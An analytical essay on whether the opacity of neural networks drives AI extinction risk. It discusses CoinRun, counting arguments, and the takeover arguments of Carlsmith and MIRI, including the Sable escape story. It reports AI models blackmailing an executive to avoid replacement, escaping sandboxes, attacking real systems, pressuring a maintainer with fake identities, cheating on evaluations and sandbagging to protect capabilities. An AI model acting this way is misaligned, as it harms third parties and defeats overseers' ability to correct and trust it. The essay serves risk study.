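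Models that people can read, such as decision trees, learn differently from neural networks, and a tree might have learned to look for the coin. But that would be because of what trees learn easily, not because people can read them. A tree could also have ended up with the same fault, as in the example of the fishermen's fingers.

Opacity did hide the agent's goal until the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues later examined part of the agent's internals. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how many points were coming. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who had made this comparison before the coin moved would have known that something was wrong and could have changed the levels.

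They might still have misidentified the goal. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, so anyone relying on those estimates would have guessed that the agent was heading for the wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, but the actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go right.

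The researchers discovered the fault by moving the coin and fixed it by varying the levels, without having to read the network. Armstrong and colleagues fixed it another way, using an algorithm that produced two candidate goals from images of the new levels, without any rewards. A person chose between the goals by looking at two pictures. After more training the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time, though it was still as opaque as before. The result deserves some caution because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper comes from the company that owns it.

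These methods work if somebody suspects that the coin might not always be at the wall, or at least has examples where it isn't. In a harder task, many features will coincide by accident and nobody will think of them all. The methods also depend on an agent behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, which a deceptively aligned network would not do. Reading the network's internals would then be one of the few ways left to find the wrong goal, so opacity would matter much more than it did in CoinRun, although it still wouldn't have created the goal.

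### Does counting possible goals prove anything?

Some researchers expect training to produce a schemer, a deceptive system that scores well in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out the argument. A network that scores well because it wants what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to score well for now. That makes for more possible schemers, so other things equal, training should be expected to produce one.

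Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody about a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on only 992 pairs. A function that gets all of these right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008 pairs. The share of such functions that gets even half of the remaining pairs right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Based on counting alone, we would therefore expect the network to be hopeless at new sums, yet such networks do learn to add.

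Ordinary training finds good networks even though bad ones are available. Another group deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and training found networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is assuming that all possibilities are equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates the problem with a puzzle about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle. Someone draws a line across the circle "at random". How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if they choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose the line's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if they choose the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Likewise,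 the probability of a "random" goal depends on how the goal is chosen. Thorstad made much the same point in the objection to counting end states, with its ten kinds of idling.

Hubinger and others replied that a corrected version of the argument holds. One correction is to count networks instead of the functions they compute. Suppose a network has 20 bits of memory. A rule that takes up 10 bits leaves the other 10 free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different networks follow it. A rule that takes up 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 networks follow it. Far more networks follow a simple rule than a complex one, which would explain why networks learn to add. But the simplest goal that fits the training need not be the one people want.

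Critics of this reply say that the argument now rests entirely on simplicity and not on counting. One of them pointed to CoinRun, where agents learned to go for the coin, although they could have learned some bizarre rule that happened to fit the 2 per cent of levels that were altered. Defenders answered that this result is weak evidence about schemers. A schemer would get the coin on every training level whatever its goal was, so extra levels would not correct that goal.

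Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has an inner goal. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting behaviour. The CoinRun agent fits this description fairly well, because its two components pointed to different places. If they are right about advanced systems too, there is less reason to expect scheming or to search inside a network for hidden goals. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

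Their objection works against anyone who infers a high probability of scheming from the number of possible goals alone. It doesn't justify so low a probability, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. According to the 2026 essay, counting provides some evidence, but less the further it strays from how developers actually train these systems. The objection also doesn't apply to CoinRun, where there were only two plausible goals and training favoured the wrong one.

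### Unwanted behaviour in language models

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated contexts, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of the open model Qwen. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the apparent purpose of supplying the bad code seems to have mattered. The experiment mostly measured answers to questions, though, and a model that gives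 malicious answers isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

In the best-known of Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" tests, also from 2025, a model with an assigned goal handled a fictional company's email. It discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80 per cent. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options. Claude also blackmailed him much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the test showed what models might do for a goal, not that training had given them a secret one.

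In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

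Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task, and that the test conditions contributed. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that no legitimate solution existed. Some agents exceeded the permitted limits even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise legitimately. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

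Anthropic found four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic first said that in three of the incidents the models believed the targets were simulated, because they wrote so in their chains of thought, but it later withdrew this explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

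In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this partly to training, in which agents had earned higher scores by probing for forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the required answer but continued for days because they wrongly thought the grading program would also check how they had found it.

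This case combines two failures that Langosco and colleagues distinguish. The first is a badly specified reward, under which unwanted behaviour scores well, as cheating did in OpenAI's training. The second is a misgeneralised goal, which the system pursues even when it scores badly or gains nothing, as when the agents kept trying to satisfy an imaginary grader. OpenAI's agents were trained on a flawed reward and then went further wrong in a new setting, while the CoinRun agent went wrong even though its reward was excellent.

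As in CoinRun, opacity seems to have hidden the problem more than it caused it. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI infers from this that the details of training matter a great deal. When testers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating. Some models wrote openly that an action might be cheating and then did it, so readable reasoning did not prevent cheating when nobody was there to act on it.

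Newer models are not consistently safer. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. But AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### Do present models have lasting goals?

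The extinction argument requires a system that keeps pursuing a goal for long enough to make a takeover worthwhile. Current agents can persist, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. But they were working on tasks that people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond those tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases.

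Models' goals also seem to depend heavily on what they have just read. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, reports that the goals testers put in the prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that all copies of a model share a single stable goal.

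A group of agents can drift towards dangerous aims that none of them started with. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

Apollo Research also found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to keep capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. A model that reasoned in the same way during training could protect a bad goal from correction, as deceptive alignment requires. Such cases may be hard to recognise. OpenAI found that after a lot of reinforcement learning, some models' reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

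## Two full statements of the extinction argument

A system with a bad goal threatens everyone only if it is also very capable, somebody deploys it, and people then fail to stop it. Two works follow this argument through every step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives each step a probability and estimates an overall probability of existential catastrophe of about 5 per cent by 2070. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues for the conclusion stated in its title.

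### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could gain from power over people.

Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true. The last column marks where opacity could matter.

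| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Developers can build them without understanding them |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | None |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Developers can't read or directly choose the goal |
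| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Developers may miss the fault before deployment |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | People may notice too late |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

The third premise is weaker than it may look. A system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and developers can influence those by limiting its abilities and access. Carlsmith thinks this might not be very hard, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults. The danger comes from faulty systems that still look attractive, because they hide their aims, because their developers are overconfident, or because a competitor will take the risk.

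The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the chance that no such disaster happens at 35 per cent, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. He puts the chance that people would contain even a disaster of that size at 60 per cent, and notes that they have held back from dangerous or objectionable technologies before, including human cloning.

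He asks readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". His total moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Combining his lowest guesses for each premise gave about 1 per cent, and combining his highest gave about 40 per cent. Splitting an argument into many premises can push the total down, because people rarely call any premise nearly certain. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

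### What removing opacity would change

Carlsmith treats opacity as one of several reasons why the third premise might be true. Another is that developers train systems on imperfect measures of what they want. In one experiment, people rated a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object, and the system learned to make the hand only appear to grasp it. A system can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect measure, as the coin game showed. A system with a bad goal may also behave well to pass tests. Finally, a mistake could spread like an escaped virus, whereas the damage from a collapsed bridge stays in one place.

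Carlsmith's discussion of "barriers to understanding" covers two problems. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly by designing each part on physical principles they understand, but they can't design a trained network this way. Better interpretability would help, though companies don't need it to train bigger models or sell them. The second problem would remain even with better interpretability. A planner much more sophisticated than any human might consider options nobody had thought of, so people could know how it worked and still fail to predict what it would do, just as someone can read a chess program and still fail to guess its next move. Carlsmith therefore writes that "mechanistic understanding" isn't the fundamental issue.

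He doesn't say how much of his 40 per cent for the third premise is due to opacity. With the other five numbers fixed, every 10 percentage points due to opacity add about 1.3 points to the total.

| Assumption | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original numbers | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Alignment becomes somewhat easier | 30% | 65% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Alignment becomes much easier | 20% | 65% | 40% | 2.6% |
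| Alignment becomes easier still | 10% | 65% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Readability halves premises 3, 4 and 5 | 20% | 32.5% | 20% | 0.6% |

The last row best represents a world with good interpretability, because people who could read a system would also be less likely to deploy a bad one and more likely to catch it afterwards. An eightfold reduction would be an enormous benefit, but it wouldn't make opacity a necessary cause, since the total reaches zero only if readability makes one of the premises certainly false. Halving the probability of the third premise alone would reduce Carlsmith's later estimate of 10 per cent to 5 per cent, his original estimate. All these differences are within his own range of uncertainty.

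Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a category that includes futures in which people live on without control. He gives this 95 per cent and says he hasn't thought about it very much. He discusses extinction under the fifth premise, as one way a system could take power, and adds that a system could instead use peaceful means such as selling useful services. His 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of existential catastrophe, not of extinction alone. If half of all disempowerments ended with everyone dead, the chance of extinction on his original numbers would be 2.7 per cent, but he gives no reason to choose that fraction over any other.

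### MIRI's argument from superintelligence

MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes a similar but shorter case to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI's research leaders are much more confident than Carlsmith, and put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Their argument concerns a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods.

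The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also add more chips to a computer, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be. Progress seems unlikely to end at human level, but we can infer less from these comparisons about how quickly AI will pass that level in work that is harder to score than a game of Go.

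MIRI expects self-improvement to make the transition quick. An AI system that was good at AI research could help build a better one, which would be better still at the research. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one larger or smaller. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 100 and its first improvement adds 10. If each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the system never gets past 120. If each adds one and a half times as much, it passes 1,000 on the tenth improvement.

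Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives reasons to expect something closer to the first pattern. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. By one estimate he cites, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also depends on slow steps, such as building hardware, that faster thinking doesn't speed up by much. One reply is that AI researchers can be copied, so their number might grow faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's evidence isn't enough to determine which effect would be larger, but it is a reason not to treat an explosion as the default.

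An extinction argument doesn't have to assume an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's doesn't, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of AI systems at roughly human level might be enough if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. Rapid self-improvement would leave people less time. One reader of MIRI's essay commented that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely. That is one person's judgement, but it shows how much of the disagreement is about how long people will have to learn from weaker systems.

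### Goals that training doesn't fix

MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goal, because developers can't yet make a system adopt a goal they choose. Training rewards only behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour, as in the coin game. MIRI thinks developers are still a long way from even having the problem described in many stories about AI, where a system pursues the goal it was given with terrible results, as with the cancer cure that gives everyone tumours.

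MIRI describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed. *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page on the book's website, adds that they violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions. If developers could read a system's goal, they would know what it was pursuing, but they would still need a way to train a system with a different goal.

Opacity matters more to the claim that there may be only one attempt. Engineers normally improve a technology by letting it fail and fixing it. If a system could take over the world, its first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it, and tests on weaker systems might not reveal the fault. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse great power. Any system clever enough to be dangerous would behave well until it had a real opportunity.

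That difficulty arises because people must infer the goal from behaviour. If they could read the goal directly, they could learn it before the first attempt, while the system was still harmless. But they would have developed their reading tools on weaker systems, so the first real test of those tools would also be on a system that might be able to defeat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story about one possible course of events. A company called Galvanic trains a system called Sable, which reasons in a form that people can't read. Sable hides its aims, copies itself outside the company, and gains money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment, and uses that dependence to build an industrial base. Once it no longer needs people, it puts the Earth to other uses and they die. Readable reasoning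 might well have allowed Galvanic to stop Sable early, if somebody there had been reading it and had been willing to shut the system down. Extinction would then have required another, less careful company.

### The machinery that makes it work

MIRI expects little from interpretability because "the same machinery" makes a superintelligence dangerous and makes it work. For example, a system in charge of building a railway might find a new supplier when one goes bankrupt, change the route when a river floods the site, and look for a way round a manager who decides to cancel the project. Nobody could remove its ability to find ways round obstacles without also losing its ability to deal with suppliers and rivers. MIRI says that networks contain no dedicated "badness" circuits for developers to monitor or cut out, and that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle"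 in another.

This is a strong argument against making a system safe by deleting part of it, but a weaker one against reading its plans. Someone who could follow the railway system's plans would see whether it meant to go around a river or around a manager, even if the same circuits produced both plans. The argument also leaves open whether developers could change the goal and keep the machinery, as a programmer can with a chess program that stores its goal in separate code. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent network's goal would be separable in this way. The agent in the coin game had two components that pointed to different places.

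MIRI also warns that training a system against dangerous-looking thoughts can leave it thinking the same things in a form that developers no longer recognise. If so, developers could keep reading a system's thoughts only as long as they didn't train against what they read. Tools for reading those thoughts could still be useful if developers used them carefully.

### Why indifference would kill

MIRI, unlike Carlsmith, argues for the step from disempowerment to extinction. A superintelligence wouldn't need to hate anyone, any more than builders hate the weeds on a construction site. MIRI gives three reasons why its indifference would be fatal:

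- People live on air, water, food and sunlight, and a system could use the same matter and energy for its own goal.
- People could build a second superintelligence with a different goal, so removing them removes a source of rivals.
- Even a system that saw no threat in people might build so much machinery so fast that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

Some economists' reasoning about comparative advantage suggests that a superior system might keep people around to trade with. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 units of research or 100 of food, while a person can produce 1 unit of food or almost no research. The machine gives up one unit of research for each unit of food it grows, so it gains by buying the person's food for less than one unit of research per unit. MIRI answers that trade stops being attractive when one side can gain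 more by taking over the other's resources. If the land that feeds the person could support hardware worth more than the person's food, the machine does better by replacing the person. MIRI says people treated horses this way after the invention of the car, turning surplus horses into glue.

The horse example supports MIRI's point about usefulness, but it also shows that a species can survive without being useful. Tens of millions of horses are alive today, largely because people like them. A very small amount of concern was enough to prevent their extinction, although it didn't save most of the horses or give any of them control. To conclude that everyone would die, MIRI therefore has to assume that a superintelligence would give human survival practically no weight. It argues that most possible goals would be bad for people, just as most lottery tickets lose. This is a counting argument,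 and such arguments are weak when nobody knows how training selects a goal.

Much like Thorstad, Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that a reason to seek some power isn't a reason to seek all of it regardless of the consequences. He adds that states also have conflicting goals, and this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts that they will needs to describe how it would happen and why the people in charge would allow it.

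Cappelen and colleagues replied that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable strength. People might be unable to deter a vastly stronger system. They also suggested that a system would be more likely to fight if people constantly replaced it, took the products of its work and frustrated its goals. Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, worried about a future of permanent poverty. Cappelen and colleagues answered that if competition for resources gave AI systems a reason to push people down to subsistence, it would also give them a reason to push people further, to extinction. This argument directly supports the last step, and it works if competition alone determines how AI systems treat people. A system with even a weak preference for keeping people alive could stop at subsistence.

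### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues test the pessimistic argument with four stories of how humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but have no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure.

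Interpretability matters most to oversight, which depends on people detecting a system's plans. The last column below shows the same calculation with a 90 per cent chance that oversight works and the other numbers unchanged.

| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | With 90% oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
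| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 3.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 5.3% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3% |

Good oversight would help the pessimist most, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could sustain it over the few thousand years they are considering. Human supervisors miss things and shutdown switches fail. A 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also expect safety methods to fall behind new capabilities from time to time, and developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

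This result depends heavily on the long horizon. A small constant risk of nuclear war would look just as hopeless over the same period, and the three philosophers accept that states might also cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time. They also define "destruction" more broadly than extinction, to include a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The table's percentages are therefore upper limits on the chance of extinction for each viewpoint.

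Better oversight could even increase the danger. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful AI gets past the same safeguards in 2040 and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped development in time. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to turn any accidents that do occur into support for a ban, but they don't recommend causing accidents or letting them happen. A tool that exposed a dangerous plan in plain language might build that support without the loss of a city, and they do count near-accidents among the events that could persuade people.

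The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of stories is incomplete because several superhuman systems might exist at once, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story. If half the systems were aligned and all of them bargained peacefully, people might get half the world's resources, which is better than an even chance of getting everything or nothing. They added that the systems might fight instead, and that misaligned ones might find it easy to kill people whatever the others did. They accepted that omitting stories makes their estimates too high, but they doubted that the error was large.

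Their more modest conclusion holds up better than any single row of the table. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To put the chance of destruction below 5 per cent, that person must also be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed. It is hard to be that confident about methods for controlling systems that nobody has built.

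### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the idea of a superintelligence that easily overcomes every obstacle. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than the technology will. An AI system might discover a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. They think many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics overlook such bottlenecks.

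They also take self-improvement seriously and have tested for it. AI has advanced rapidly on research tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that an important part of the self-improvement feedback loop was still missing in 2026, but it is little evidence of how long that part will stay missing. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

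It matters to the extinction argument whether a dangerous system would have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over, but it does less to limit a system that breaks into computers or recruits helpers without permission. MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times faster wouldn't make technology advance 10,000 times faster, because other steps would still take time. It expects a superintelligence to shorten these delays by planning more carefully, running fewer tests, and working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. Nobody has shown how far such methods could shorten the delays, and the claim that people would have no time to respond depends on this.

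Kapoor and colleagues want society to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one of a broad set of protections. Resilience would mainly lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, because a society that could contain a rogue system might survive having built one. It would help whether or not anyone understood how the system worked.

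Opacity may itself be one of the things that slow the adoption of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observed that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, partly because models that are hard to understand are also hard to test for every situation they might meet. A hospital or an electricity company that could understand how a model works might trust it sooner and give it more control. This would be a benefit if that understanding was accurate, but if it was reassuring and wrong, better interpretability would have removed a reason for caution and given a misaligned system the access it needed to cause harm.

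## The argument that opacity itself is the danger

Carlsmith and MIRI count opacity as one reason among several to expect a catastrophe. A shorter argument puts it at the centre. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out in four steps:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems differently. They start with a random system and keep modifying it until it behaves as they want, so they don't understand the mechanism they end up with.
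3. A system whose mechanism nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted effects than one that people understand well.
4. If such a system is powerful, the unwanted effects may be catastrophic.

Katja Grace and her co-authors wrote this argument for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and listed two objections beside it. The argument also appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. *Ten arguments* names people who have spoken well of most of the ten, but it names nobody for this one. Amodei comes closest to advocating it, in an essay on interpretability published eight months after Grace's page.

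### Technology that worked before anyone understood it

Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding in AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is too strong. Grace and colleagues point out that drug developers often work by trial and error and know little about the mechanism. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. People have also bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. A footnote to Amodei's own essay lists economies among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

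Trials can give evidence that something is safe even when nobody understands how it works. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has a serious reaction. If the true rate of reactions were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. But the calculation assumes that later patients resemble the ones in the trial and that the drug acts the same way outside it. Doctors must also be able to withdraw the drug if the trial missed something.

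All of these assumptions could fail for an advanced AI system. Its users will put it in situations that nobody tested, and a takeover would leave no chance to withdraw it. The system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Amodei reports in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, which a pill can't do. So testing may stop working as a substitute for understanding, but opacity alone wouldn't be the reason. The system would also have to be able to recognise a test and have some reason to behave better in one.

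The second step, about how developers make AI systems, is well supported. According to Sharkey and colleagues, developers still generally train, evaluate, monitor and debug modern systems with techniques that don't rely on understanding their internals. But the mechanisms may still be discovered, as aspirin's was decades after people began using it.

### More likely than what, and how bad?

Whether an opaque system is more likely to have unwanted effects depends on what it is compared with. Understanding how a network works makes it safer only if people act on what they find, by repairing the network or refusing to deploy it.

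In practice, the alternative to an opaque network is often a readable program that does the job worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, a 2026 paper, describes a shift over three decades from interpretable algorithms based on expert knowledge to models that perform far better but that people can't interpret. A hospital that went back to a readable but less accurate program for diagnosing scans might be able to explain every diagnosis and still get more of them wrong. Opacity makes rare, strange failures harder to foresee, but that is a narrower claim than that opacity itself is the danger.

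The larger gap is the size of the harm. Grace and colleagues also object that the argument gives a reason to think the risks are unusually high but no indication of their scale. Suppose opacity makes a serious fault ten times as likely, raising the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The probability of extinction is that 1 per cent multiplied by the chance that such a fault kills everyone. If that chance is 1 in 10, the result is 0.1 per cent. If it is zero, the extra faults add no risk of extinction. Only the word "powerful" in the argument's last step is relevant to that chance, and a system can be powerful at one task without being able to do much else.

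### An opaque tool with no goal

Programs that predict protein shapes are a good test case for this argument. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) includes them among poorly interpretable systems, alongside language models and image generators. Such a program receives a sequence of amino acids and estimates where the atoms will lie, and it does nothing else.

The predictor's worst unexpected error is a wrong shape that looks right, which might waste a year of a laboratory's work. It takes no actions, so there is no evident way for it to cause extinction by itself. Somebody could use its predictions to help design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would supply the goal, and more accurate predictions would help them more. Understanding how the predictor works wouldn't remove this danger.

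If a company connected a network that proposes new molecules to an automated laboratory that makes them, an unexpected output could kill people. But the network wouldn't design another molecule to kill the survivors, or resist when staff cut the power. A fault could kill everyone only if it happened to set off a long series of events, any of which people might interrupt.

In a simple model, persistence greatly changes the odds. Suppose extinction requires ten steps, and a blind process has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. A system that can try each step up to 50 times, moving on when it succeeds, has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, chance of completing any given step and about a 95 per cent chance of completing all ten. The numbers are invented, and the second result is too high if people would stop the system after its early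 failures. Still, the difference comes entirely from goal-directedness and the capability to keep trying. Opacity matters in this model if it keeps people from noticing the attempts.

An opaque system without goals could do great damage in other ways. If an army connected one to its nuclear weapons, a false alarm might start a war, and soldiers would carry out the remaining steps. Amodei notes that AI systems could also all fail together, because companies share many training techniques and most systems may derive from a few base models. Imagine 1,000 power stations, each with a separately designed control program that has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault. About ten of them will be faulty. If all the stations run copies of one program instead, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will be faulty, and otherwise none will be. The average is still ten, but only in the second case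 can the whole grid fail at once. That would be a catastrophe, though it is hard to see how a blackout would kill everyone.

Experts seem to consider opacity a less severe risk than dangerous capabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts placed AI with dangerous capabilities among the five most severe, but not lack of transparency. However, they were rating many kinds of harm over the next five years, not extinction specifically.

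Scientist AI, a proposed design, would have to become good at predicting almost everything while remaining as passive as the protein predictor, and it is less clear whether that is possible.

### Amodei's version

In his 2025 essay, Amodei traces the danger to training as well as opacity. He argues that training might give a system the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, which ordinary software would never develop by itself. Because the system is opaque, developers can't predict such behaviour well, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to prove that the danger exists, which makes it hard to win support for addressing it. They can question the model, but Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

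He treats misuse in the same way. Developers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. That would be valuable, but the knowledge and the malicious user would still exist even if the model were perfectly readable.

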